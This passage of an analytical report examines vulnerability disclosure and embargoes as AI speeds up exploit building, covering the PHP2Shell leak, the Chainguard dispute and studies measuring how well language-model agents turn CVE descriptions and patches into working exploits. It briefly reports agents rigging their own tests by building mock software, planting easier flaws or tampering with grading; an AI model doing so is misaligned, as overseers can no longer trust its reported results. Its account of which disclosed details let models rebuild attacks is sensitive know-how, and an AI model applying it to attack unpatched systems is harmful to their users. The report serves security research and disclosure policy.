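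The reports were less independent than they look. The Foundation says that OpenAI made its discovery separately, but Calif was working within OpenAI's programme, so both discoveries followed from the same decision to examine PHP. Searching with AI did not guarantee success either. The Foundation had helped to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it says the full impact became clear only with the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz.

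Fixing PHP took many organisations because the project publishes source code, while most users install a version built by others. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) interviewed the PHP Foundation's security engineer about the preparations. The fix had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the maintainers of ready-made server packages. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block attacks on servers that would not be patched in time. A Foundation board member said close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo.

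With that many participants, a secret may leak even if each one is very reliable. If each of 100 organisations independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Moussouris adds that every new finder is another possible source of a leak, and thinks the research community has outgrown the polite requests for silence that Kaminsky relied on.

The last six days went as follows, with times in UTC.

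| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells the software supplier Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard says it finds the same issue that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details. Amazon's sensors record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin circulating online |
| Later on 20 October | PHP brings its release forward by a day. Calif mistakenly posts a video of its proof of concept |
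| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 10:37 | The security company CrowdSec blocks its first attempted attack |
| 21 October, 13:34 | The CVE records appear |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases its patches |

The identifiers leaked in a post on the forum Hacker News. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the poster also gave a range of affected versions and said that attackers could take over servers. The poster later said they had not known of any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. An embargo binds only the people who have agreed to it, and identifiers can spread far beyond that group.

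Calif's video did more damage because it revealed further details. The Foundation believes that copies of the deleted video sped up other people's attempts to build exploits (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026). Defenders also used the leaked material. CrowdSec turned it into a blocking rule, which was running nearly four hours before PHP released its patches (CrowdSec, *PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026).

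Kaminsky's secret came out after patches were available, so everyone who read Matasano's post could protect themselves at once. But PHP's users learned that their servers were at risk about 23 hours before most of them could get a fix. The Foundation could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. In the meantime, the European Union's computer emergency team advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking exposed applications off the public internet.

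### The dispute over Chainguard

Chainguard, which supplies ready-to-run software packages called images, had received PHP's patch in advance so that its users could update on release day. It published its patched images more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in a post. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) presents his defence alongside the Foundation's reply.

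Lorenc gave three reasons for releasing early. Chainguard had found the bug and built an exploit with very little effort, so he assumed others could too. A good deal of information was already public. He also said that several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed by the evening of 20 October that attackers were using exploits. He argued that the rules of coordinated disclosure permit early release in that situation, and pointed out that anyone, not just customers, could download the repaired images. He said he had notified the group immediately, and he apologised to PHP's maintainers for the extra stress.

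Nils Adermann, the board member who wrote the Foundation's statement, denied the central claim, saying that nobody had confirmed an exploit and that the reports in the group's chat described people probing and trying. The Foundation said its security team had been testing exploits as they appeared online and had found none that worked by the time of the release. Adermann also said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. He and Lorenc may both be right about this, since neither specified whom Chainguard told or when.

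The Foundation's main objection was that an attacker could compare Chainguard's repaired images with the old ones and work out the flaw while people who do not use Chainguard still had no patch. Volker Dusch, the Foundation's security engineer, told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster. If he is right, Lorenc's evidence that an AI model had found the bug easily was also a reason to hold the images back.

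Both sides accepted that attacks can justify an early release. In its 20 October announcement, PHP had reserved the right to publish sooner if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. The two sides disagreed about whether that had happened and who was entitled to decide.

Later evidence favours the Foundation on whether working exploits existed, but does not quite settle it. Amazon reported on 22 October that it had seen an attempt five days earlier, before any public leak, so somebody outside the embargo probably knew something. But Amazon could not determine whether the attempt would have worked on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts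 said they knew of no successful attempt, and most of the exploits in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions. A standard protection that places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses was stopping many of them.

The researcher Marcus Hutchins told Greig that companies were using "exploitation" to mean both targeted attacks by skilled groups and mass attempts with code that did not work. Lorenc and Adermann may have been describing the same chat messages. A small, targeted attack could have escaped notice, and a Google analyst warned that some might already have begun.

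By 25 October CrowdSec had seen 1,187 internet addresses send requests aimed at the flaws. Half of them had sent only one request, and the company knew of no publicly confirmed compromise. Its data cannot show whether attackers were active when Lorenc made his decision, because its blocking rule went live two and a half hours after Chainguard published. The data do suggest that the early images had little effect, good or bad. Nobody is known to have built a working attack from them or to have needed them in those six hours.

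Lorenc could not have known this in advance, and his decision would set a poor precedent even if it did no harm. Barnes, who sides firmly with the Foundation, argues that if reports of probing can end an embargo then no embargo can last, because somebody is always probing. The problem is worse in a large group. If each of 100 vendors may judge for itself when the danger justifies publication, the embargo ends as soon as the most anxious one is convinced. A rule that one person or body makes the decision would avoid this, but vendors would then depend on that decision-maker's judgement and availability.

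### What a hint can do

In his account of 16 October, Lorenc says that after hearing something was coming in PHP, his team found the same issue that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Moussouris comments that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". The hint Lorenc's team heard was only level 2 on the seven-level scale of detail.

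Lorenc's account may overstate what Chainguard achieved, because he was defending a contested decision and the ease of the discovery was one of his arguments. He also said that when the full details arrived the next day, some of Chainguard's findings matched the original report. This implies that others did not, and the team may not have known until then which ones did. That uncertainty would not matter to an attacker, who could use any serious flaw in PHP.

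It is hard to say whether this was independent discovery or reconstruction. If the same prompt would have found the flaw on any other night, the hint affected only when Chainguard found it, and attackers with a similar model could have found it without a hint. If Chainguard would otherwise have spent that night on another project, the hint mattered a great deal. Suppose a team can search one project a night and has 1,000 equally promising ones to choose from. It would need about 500 nights on average to reach PHP without the hint, and one night with it.

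A team with the resources to search all 1,000 projects at once gains nothing from the hint. Hints therefore become less valuable to attackers as searching requires fewer resources, but only because independent discovery becomes more likely. One anecdote is not enough to separate the two effects, but researchers could do so by testing the same model on the same software with and without the hint.

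What a finder should do depends on whether the risk is hints, leaks or independent discovery. Larder's researcher can guard against hints by keeping the library's name to herself until the patch is ready. Project Zero's early notices reveal roughly what Chainguard heard, but without suggesting that something unusually serious is coming. The researcher can guard against leaks by telling fewer people, but this leaves some distributors unprepared on release day. Neither precaution helps against independent discovery, and the only defence is to finish the patch sooner. The Linux kernel's developers already assume that others will find the bugs an AI model has found, so they no longer want embargoes for them.

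In the PHP2Shell case, at least three parties had reported the same root cause by late August, an outsider found it from a hint, and identifiers and a video leaked before the patch. Yet there is no confirmed case of an attacker using the flaw successfully in that time. Researchers had shared it widely but had not given attackers a dependable exploit for ordinary servers. This protected users after the embargo failed, but only because these particular flaws were hard to exploit. By 23 October, the security company VulnCheck had developed a way around the memory protection that was hindering attackers.

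## Rebuilding an attack from a partial description

Chainguard's overnight discovery in PHP is one case, so it cannot show how often a partial description is enough to build an attack or how much each extra detail helps. Researchers have measured both by giving a program or an AI model part of the published information about a flaw and checking whether it could produce an attack. Their results test the second premise of withholding, that attackers cannot quickly work out the withheld details from what the finder publishes.

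### Exploits from patches in 2008

Attackers had long studied patches by hand, and by 2008 a program could do some of that work. That year, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tried to generate exploits automatically for five Microsoft programs with recent security patches.

Many flaws exist because a program accepts input that it should reject, and programmers usually repair them by adding a check. Larder's patch would check that the number at the top of an archive is not too large. An archive that fails the new check would probably cause trouble in the old version, so the patch reveals both where the flaw is and what triggers it. Brumley and colleagues could therefore treat the task as a search. Given the old program *P*, the repaired program *P′* and a rule φ that labels each run as safe or unsafe, their software looked for an input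 *x* that meets two conditions:

φ(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*P′*(*x*)) = safe

Brumley and colleagues' method found an exploit for all five programs, usually within a few minutes and at best in under 30 seconds. Some of the flaws had no published exploit that the team knew of. Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80 percent of computers, so the team concluded that defenders should assume anyone with a patch also has an exploit.

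Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a post on a security company's blog, called this overstated. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke the rule φ as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Errata Security objected that a fully working exploit takes many steps, and that the method automated only one of them, and only in certain cases. On the seven-level scale of detail, the software went from level 5, the patch, to level 6, a proof of concept. It also worked only with patches that added a check, so it couldn't use a repair that simply reserved more memory.

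### What each extra detail was worth

A language model can start from less than a patch because it can read a description written for people. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested an agent (a model that can use tools and act on the results) built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87 percent) when it had the CVE description and one (7 percent) when it did not, according to Madhavapeddy (2026) in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. This suggests that GPT-4 could exploit a flaw somebody had pointed out but could rarely find one itself.

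The 15 flaws are a weak basis for a general rate. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) complained that Fang and colleagues had neither explained how they chose the flaws nor published their prompts. Zhao's team ran their own test on 100 flaws in open-source web applications. They drew the flaws at random from five common types and kept those they could reproduce, which took more than 600 hours of work.

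Zhao and colleagues gave two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, increasing amounts of information about each flaw. Each model had three attempts, and a flaw counted as solved only if all three produced a working proof of concept.

| What the models received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The CVE description | 8% | 8% |
| The description and the patch | 13% | 20% |
| The description, the patch and the files it changed | 21% | 34% |
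| The description, the patch and the relevant functions from the whole program | 38% | 54% |
| The same, with step-by-step guidance and feedback on failed attempts | 68% | 72% |

All eight successes from a description alone relied on unusually informative descriptions. Three explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five identified its cause, for example by naming the vulnerable component and the input that reached it, and the programs involved had no further protection. A finder who disclosed only the type of flaw would have given these models very little useful information.

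Adding the patch raised GPT-4o's success rate by five percentage points and DeepSeek-R1's by 12, because a patch often reveals the cause of the flaw. Adding the changed files raised the rates by another eight and 14 points. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the models could not tell how to reach the flaw. A web application may run the vulnerable code only after a visitor has passed through several other pages, and in 86 percent of its failures DeepSeek-R1 lacked information about that route.

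The researchers then supplied the functions involved in the flaw and in the route to it, which added 17 points for GPT-4o and 20 for DeepSeek-R1. Supplying whole files worked less well, probably because the irrelevant code was distracting. The last step added 30 and 18 points, respectively. It combined worked examples with reports on why an attempt had failed, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

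Only the first two rows depend on what a finder or maintainer discloses. All the programs were open source, so anyone could have downloaded the files and functions in the other rows. For DeepSeek-R1, publishing the patch added 12 points, while further work on material that was already public added 52. In 2025 people did much of that work by hand, including running the attempts and judging whether they had succeeded. Once an agent can read a whole program and run its own tests, an attacker who has the patch can match the result in the bottom row without people doing that work.

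Requiring three successes out of three also understates the danger. If a model exploits a flaw in half of its attempts, all three attempts will work only 12.5 percent of the time, but at least one will work 87.5 percent of the time, and an attacker needs only one. The difference was probably smaller here because Zhao and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers less random. But the standard for a proof of concept was sometimes low. For one type of flaw, making the database report an error was enough.

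### Flaws newer than the models

The flaws in that test dated from 2017 to 2024, so the models' training data might have included accounts of some of them. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by giving the models only CVE identifiers, and the models produced attacks on the wrong software or the wrong type of flaw. This rules out recall from the identifier alone, but a description or a piece of code might still trigger recall.

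Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, avoided the problem by using flaws published after the training data of the two OpenAI models they used, o3 and o4-mini, ended. They ran CVE-Genie, their system of cooperating agents, on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025. For each flaw, CVE-Genie collected the public record and any linked patch or advisory, installed the vulnerable software, wrote an exploit, and wrote a separate check that the exploit worked. It succeeded on 428 flaws, or 51 percent, within three runs, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

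In many of these cases the advisory already included a proof of concept, though Ullah and colleagues count 231 successes without one. Their breakdown by type better shows how much a proof of concept helped. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, CVE-Genie reproduced 56 percent of those with a public proof of concept (178 of 319) and 43 percent of those without (117 of 271). The count of 117 is hard to reconcile with the 231, which would imply that flaws without a proof of concept were easier overall. Even by the lower count, the system built more than 100 exploits with no example to copy.

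Ullah and colleagues also tested CVE-Genie with information deliberately removed, using 15 flaws it reproduced reliably when it had everything and allowing three runs on each. It reproduced 11 without the advisory and its proof of concept, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the CVE description. Withholding everything but the description therefore stopped the system on only 6 of these flaws, though they were easy ones and the same success rate should not be expected elsewhere.

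In other cases, withholding details made the attack more expensive to rebuild. One of the 15 flaws let an outsider crash a Python library. CVE-Genie rebuilt the attack in nine minutes for $0.67 when it had the patch but no advisory. With the description alone, it needed two runs, which took 20 minutes and cost $4.50 in total. The patch helped because it came with a test that the library's developer had written to keep the mistake from returning, and that test closely resembled the proof of concept. A maintainer who publishes such a test with the patch is therefore close to publishing level 6 as well as level 5.

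*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower success rates that October. The team tried 20 agents on three flaws, then tested the best three on 80 recent flaws in web software. The agents received the source code and the CVE description. The most successful agent, OpenHands running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 10 percent of the flaws in one attempt and 22.5 percent in three.

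Much of the difference comes from setup. Liu and colleagues made the agents install and start each vulnerable application from scratch, which the best combination managed for only 29 percent of the 80, whereas Zhao and colleagues had prepared their applications by hand. Liu and colleagues also barred the agents from using a web browser and stopped each run once it had taken an hour or cost $5.

The researchers ran a separate test of incomplete information on 12 flaws. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered eight of them when given proof that it had logged in, six when it had to log in by itself, and one when it had no login information. The drop came from missing login information rather than missing details about the flaws. A finder cannot withhold the login details of every site that runs the software, and an attacker may already have an account or be able to register for one.

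### Browser and Windows patches in 2026

Newer models have since far exceeded these results, even under a stricter definition of success. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested several of Anthropic's models on patches for Firefox and Windows. The strongest was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

The Firefox test used 18 patches to the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the changed lines, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the old and new versions. It had no internet access or advisory, and the researchers had removed the developers' tests from the patches. A crash counted only if it happened in the old version and not in the new one, the condition Brumley and colleagues had described 18 years earlier.

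To count as an exploit, an attack had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should never be able to reach. A crash was not enough to pass, which answers most of Errata Security's old objection. In the Windows test, the researchers supplied 21 patches without source code and Microsoft's short advisories. An exploit in that test had to give an ordinary user account full control of the computer.

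| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Memorization is unlikely to explain the Windows results, since Microsoft disclosed those flaws after the training cutoff of every model tested.

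Mythos Preview turned 16 of its 32 crashes into exploits, and Opus 4.8 turned two of its 26. Counting proofs of concept as attacks would therefore have exaggerated the danger from both models, but much more for Opus 4.8. The earlier studies mostly counted proofs of concept, so their success rates may be a poor guide to how many usable attacks the same models could have built.

Even the Firefox exploits are not complete attacks. The researchers ran the JavaScript engine by itself, and a real attacker would usually also have to get past the browser's other defences. Xiao and colleagues point out that the attacker must also find victims and avoid detection. They work for the company that sells these models, and they had switched off the safeguards on the publicly available ones.

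Attackers can still have an exploit ready before users are patched. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so a fix appears in its public code before users can install it. The median gap was 19 days for the flaws in the test. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour of starting work on a fix that would not reach users for another 18 days. Mozilla has shortened the gap by moving from monthly to roughly weekly updates. Windows users get patches directly, but a company using Microsoft's automatic service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of its machines.

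Secrecy still helps when a model cannot exploit a flaw. Suppose attackers could exploit eight in every 18 Larder-like flaws half a day after the patch, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox, and needed the 14 days assumed earlier for the other ten. If users patch half of the unpatched machines every 27 days, withholding the exploit would protect about 17 machines in every hundred on average, compared with 30 if every attack took 14 days.

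Microsoft's ratings were a poor guide for a finder who wants to know in advance which flaws will be hard to attack. The company had judged exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those, though triggering a flaw is easier than gaining control through it.

People working with less restricted models report similar speeds. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, used a language model to build a working exploit from patches to React, a popular tool for making websites, in 30 minutes. The same work used to take experienced specialists days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand has more than a decade of experience, so his case shows how much faster a model can make an expert. The Anthropic tests are better evidence about attackers who lack his skill,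 because the models worked alone.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos Preview and can refuse dangerous requests. Neither is possible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released such a model, GLM 5.3, in August 2026. Lbath and colleagues report that it built complete exploits at about the same rate as Mythos Preview on a benchmark of browser engine flaws. If the result holds outside the benchmark, a capability that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners in April was available to everyone four months later.

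Tests of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, give some reason for caution. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer ones. AISI estimated that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 had built one exploit and Opus 4.5 none. Matching Mythos Preview two months after GLM-5.2 would therefore be a very large jump for Z.ai. Models also often do better on prepared benchmark targets than elsewhere.

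Z.ai has also published a list of software flaws it says its models found. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company claims more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, in software including the Linux kernel. Z.ai presents this as help for defenders. The list is evidence that the models can find flaws, which is a different task from rebuilding an attack on a flaw somebody else has described.

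For most software, an attacker may not need the strongest open-weight model. Madhavapeddy, who maintains software written in the OCaml programming language, learned this when he tried to examine a flaw in his own project. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to help because he was not in the company's access programme for security work, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, did what he asked.

### Two cases outside the laboratory

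The flaw was a path traversal in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. It let visitors request files outside the folder the server was supposed to share. A user of the library had found it with Claude Fable, and Madhavapeddy received the report privately in August 2026. Before studying the proposed patch, he told his own agent roughly what kind of problem to look for and where. DeepSeek found several related flaws, and the agent built an exploit that worked against a test server in under a minute.

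Madhavapeddy then posted his fix publicly for other developers to review, expecting to release it within a week or two. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that somebody was automatically monitoring public code, and that an attacker now needs only a rumour of a flaw.

The first half of his account supports the second half of that conclusion reasonably well. His agent worked from the affected code and the type of flaw, which correspond to levels 3 and 4, and it needed no patch. But Madhavapeddy chose where it would search and already knew there was something to find. An attacker following a vague rumour would spend time on many false leads.

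The ten-minute figure is much less certain. Path traversal is one of the oldest attacks on web servers, and automated scanners try it constantly, whether or not anyone has just published a fix. Madhavapeddy knows his own logs, and the match may have been too close for coincidence. To judge that, outsiders would need to see how many similar requests his site received in the days before he posted the fix, and whether other cohttp servers received them at the same time.

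The story spread widely, but it remains one maintainer's account of one server. Schneier (2026) repeated it in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, a post on his popular security blog, and included a comment by the programmer Simon Willison, who thought existing embargo practices could not survive such speed. Neither Schneier nor Willison offered a second observation of the requests, and no successful attack is known.

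Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel, had worse consequences. In late April 2026, Xint published another kernel flaw, Copy Fail, which its AI system had found in about an hour. Copy Fail let an ordinary user take full control of nearly any Linux system released since 2017. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim was ready to disclose Dirty Frag and agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions so that they could prepare their patches together.

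The embargo lasted a few hours. The Decoder reports that third parties had independently discovered the same class of flaw and published it. No distribution had a patch ready when the details began to circulate, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

On that account, Dirty Frag is a case of rediscovery, and Kim's silence about the details could not have prevented it. The line between rediscovery and reconstruction is blurry, though. Copy Fail had just shown that the kernel contained serious flaws of a kind that AI could find quickly, and the people who published Dirty Frag may have been following that lead. If so, they reconstructed the flaw from a description of a different one, and the only way to prevent that is not to publish the first flaw at all.

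### Why wrong guesses cost so little

Someone who starts from a short description has to guess the rest, and most guesses are wrong. Wrong guesses matter less in software than in most fields because an attacker can check each one immediately. An attacker practising on his own copy of Larder sees within seconds whether an archive has crashed it. Once the patch is out, he has an even better check, because an archive that crashes only the unpatched version confirms that he has found the right flaw.

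An automatic check turns a low success rate into a high one. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 5 percent of its attempts. Without a way to tell which attempts work, 50 attempts leave the attacker with a pile of candidates, each very likely to fail. With one, the chance of ending up with a working attack is

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

Real attempts are not independent in this way, because some flaws are beyond a model however often it tries. CVE-Genie gained from repeated runs on its first 60 flaws, but the gains had levelled off by the seventh run. Repetition helps an attacker most with flaws that the model can solve occasionally. Mythos Preview needed little repetition. When Xiao and colleagues ran it 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox patches, it produced a crash every time for seven of them.

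CVE-Genie also allows a rough comparison between the value of information and testing. On the 15 easy flaws, it reproduced nine when it had only the description but could revise its work after a failure. It reproduced five when Ullah and colleagues gave it all the public information but allowed no revisions. For this system, being able to try again helped more than the patch, the advisory and the proof of concept combined, though 15 flaws are too few for a precise estimate and the revisions also helped it install the software.

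Testing an exploit only helps if the agent has not rigged the test. Ullah and colleagues found that their agents sometimes built a mock version of the software when they could not install the real one, or planted a flaw that was easier to exploit. They added other agents to catch this. Without these checks, only eight of the 15 reproductions were sound. Xiao and colleagues also had to check that their models had not tampered with the grading. An attacker whose agent rigs a test will find out when the exploit fails on a real target.

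Attackers cannot test every attack privately, because some software runs only on its owner's servers and some needs expensive equipment or an account that outsiders cannot get. They then have to try every guess on the live system, which is slow and may be noticed. Withholding details is more useful in those cases, even against a capable model. A private test can also mislead if the target has defences that the attacker's copy lacks, as with the PHP2Shell exploits that worked only in laboratory conditions.

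## How fast flaws are fixed and attacked, before and after AI

A model that rebuilds a withheld attack in an hour can eliminate most of the time a finder gains by withholding it. This harms users only if attackers actually work that way and defenders would have used the extra time. Researchers have measured attackers' and defenders' behavior since the early 2000s, so the 2026 figures can be compared with a long record. That record is relevant mainly to the third and fourth premises of withholding, that defenders use the time they gain and that secrecy hinders them less than it hinders attackers.

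### Whether publicity speeds up vendors

Bugtraq's supporters believed that vendors fixed a flaw sooner once the public knew about it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would cut its average time from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster.

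The result depends on statistical adjustment. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long flaws went unpatched, using the team's data for 2001 to 2003. The raw curves for public and privately reported flaws contradicted the popular belief that publicity leads to faster patches.

This does not necessarily contradict the original finding. A flaw that its vendor fixes within a week has little time to become public first, so quickly fixed flaws tend to end up in the private group. Finders may also be more careful to keep severe flaws private, which vendors fix faster anyway. A fair test has to track each flaw over time and measure whether its chance of being patched changes on the day the flaw becomes public, as the original team tried to do.

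### Attacks before and after disclosure

Publicity about a flaw also reaches attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured its effect on attacks with honeypots, computers with no legitimate users that are set up to attract attacks. They collected the traffic reaching 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They then chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the traffic that matched a known attack on each one.

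At any time, each flaw was secret, public but unpatched, or patched. The researchers compared the number of attacks on each flaw before and after its status changed, using flaws that were still secret as a control group.

| Change | Effect on attacks per machine per day | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | 0.33 |
| Patching a flaw that was already public | −0.48 | 0.24 |
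| Publishing a flaw and its patch together | +0.25 | 0.20 |

The estimates fit the case for coordinated disclosure, since publishing a flaw with its patch brought fewer extra attacks than publishing it alone. But they are fragile, partly because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Arora and colleagues also found that patching a public flaw appeared to reduce attacks when their regression accounted for the time since each event, but to increase them by 0.17 a day when it didn't.

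They also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days if there was one. They concluded that patches helped attackers build their tools. Vendors may have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers found most attractive, so patches may not explain the whole difference. Still, attackers seem to have been learning from patches long before AI could help them.

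Honeypots miss attackers who choose their victims, so Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for attacks on ordinary computers, using data from 11 million machines that ran Symantec's security products. They matched records of which program files each machine had downloaded, and when, with records of which files Symantec's antivirus software later recognised as attacks on a known flaw. If a machine had downloaded such a file before the flaw became public, someone had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

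Bilge and Dumitras found 18 of these flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The secret attacks had lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a mean of 312 days. For 15 of the flaws, the attackers had targeted fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

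The size of that increase is uncertain because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, often because the attackers used documents or web pages, or varied the file from victim to victim. But the pattern supports the weaker case for secrecy, which applies when an attacker finds a flaw first. Secrecy kept most other attackers from using the flaws, although it did not protect the original victims.

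Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared how attacks spread after full disclosure and after limited disclosure, in which the vendor learns of the flaw first, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Under full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms.

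However, the total number of attacks was about the same, because the attacks also ended sooner. In their summary for the LSE Business Review, the researchers reason that attackers give up when an attack stops working, so full disclosure must have made firms protect themselves earlier. They do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were being published, possibly because security staff were busy.

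An unchanged total is consistent with a 100,000-fold increase because the two studies compared different things. Bilge and Dumitras measured the increase in attacks after secrecy ends, which also happens under coordinated disclosure. Larder's researcher should expect more attacks after she publishes, whichever method she chooses. Her choice affects when they begin and whether users have a patch by then.

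Together, the four studies support keeping flaws secret for a limited time. Disclosure attracts attackers, which is a reason to wait for a patch. But it also seems to get vendors and users to act, so there is reason not to wait indefinitely. None of the studies measured the damage from attacks. They count a failed probe the same as an attack that shuts down a hospital, so they cannot show whether faster repairs are worth earlier attacks.

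### The rise in reported flaws in 2026

These studies cover a period when people found flaws by hand or with simple automated tools. Lbath and colleagues extended the record into the period of capable AI with public data up to October 2026. They counted 89,749 CVE records published in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

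Six organisations accounted for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, Microsoft, and the developers of Chrome and the Linux kernel. The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after rising no more than 1.3-fold in any year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers, rose 1.6-fold. So far, the owners of code appear to have gained the most from using AI to search it for flaws.

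That explanation is plausible but hard to prove. Only 2,290 of the records list an AI system as the finder, and most list no tool. A CVE record also gives the date when somebody reported a flaw, and the flaw may be much older. In the software whose age Lbath and colleagues could determine, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October as in 2025. An attacker could have found any of those bugs during that decade, so reporting them closes existing holes.

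The immediate effect is more work for everyone who installs patches. Issuers rated 46 percent of flaws critical or high in severity in 2025 and 56 percent from July to October 2026. If those shares also hold for unrated records, there were about 1,800 severe flaws a month in 2025 and about 9,500 in October 2026. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods suggests that publishing an unpatched flaw would now do more harm than their averages indicate.

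### Repair times

To check whether vendors take longer over each flaw when they have twice as many to fix, Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to produce a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

The stable median might reflect the deadline more than vendors' capacity. It was always slightly below 120 days, as it would be if vendors scheduled repairs to finish just in time. A vendor that could work twice as fast would have little reason to, and one under growing pressure could still meet the deadline by neglecting reports without one. This explanation fits the finding that the prospect of publicity affects when vendors act.

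The sample has two other limitations. None of its advisories credits an AI system, so it shows how vendors handled other reports while AI-generated ones were also arriving. The median also covers only finished repairs, so if a vendor completed its easy repairs on time and left 1,000 difficult ones open, the median would not show the backlog. The most recent quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, which could be an early sign of strain. But it covered only six weeks and 28 repairs, so the high median could also be chance.

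Chrome's developers have become somewhat faster at fixing bugs reported by outsiders. The median time fell from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues do not establish why. The reports may have included better evidence, or the bugs may have been easier to fix.

### Different ways to time an attack

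It is harder to tell whether attacks now come sooner after disclosure, and two measures give results that look contradictory. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has reliable evidence of attacks. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing there. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes a "time to exploit", which it measures from the patch to the first observed attack.

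| What the figure measures | Which flaws count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the record | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
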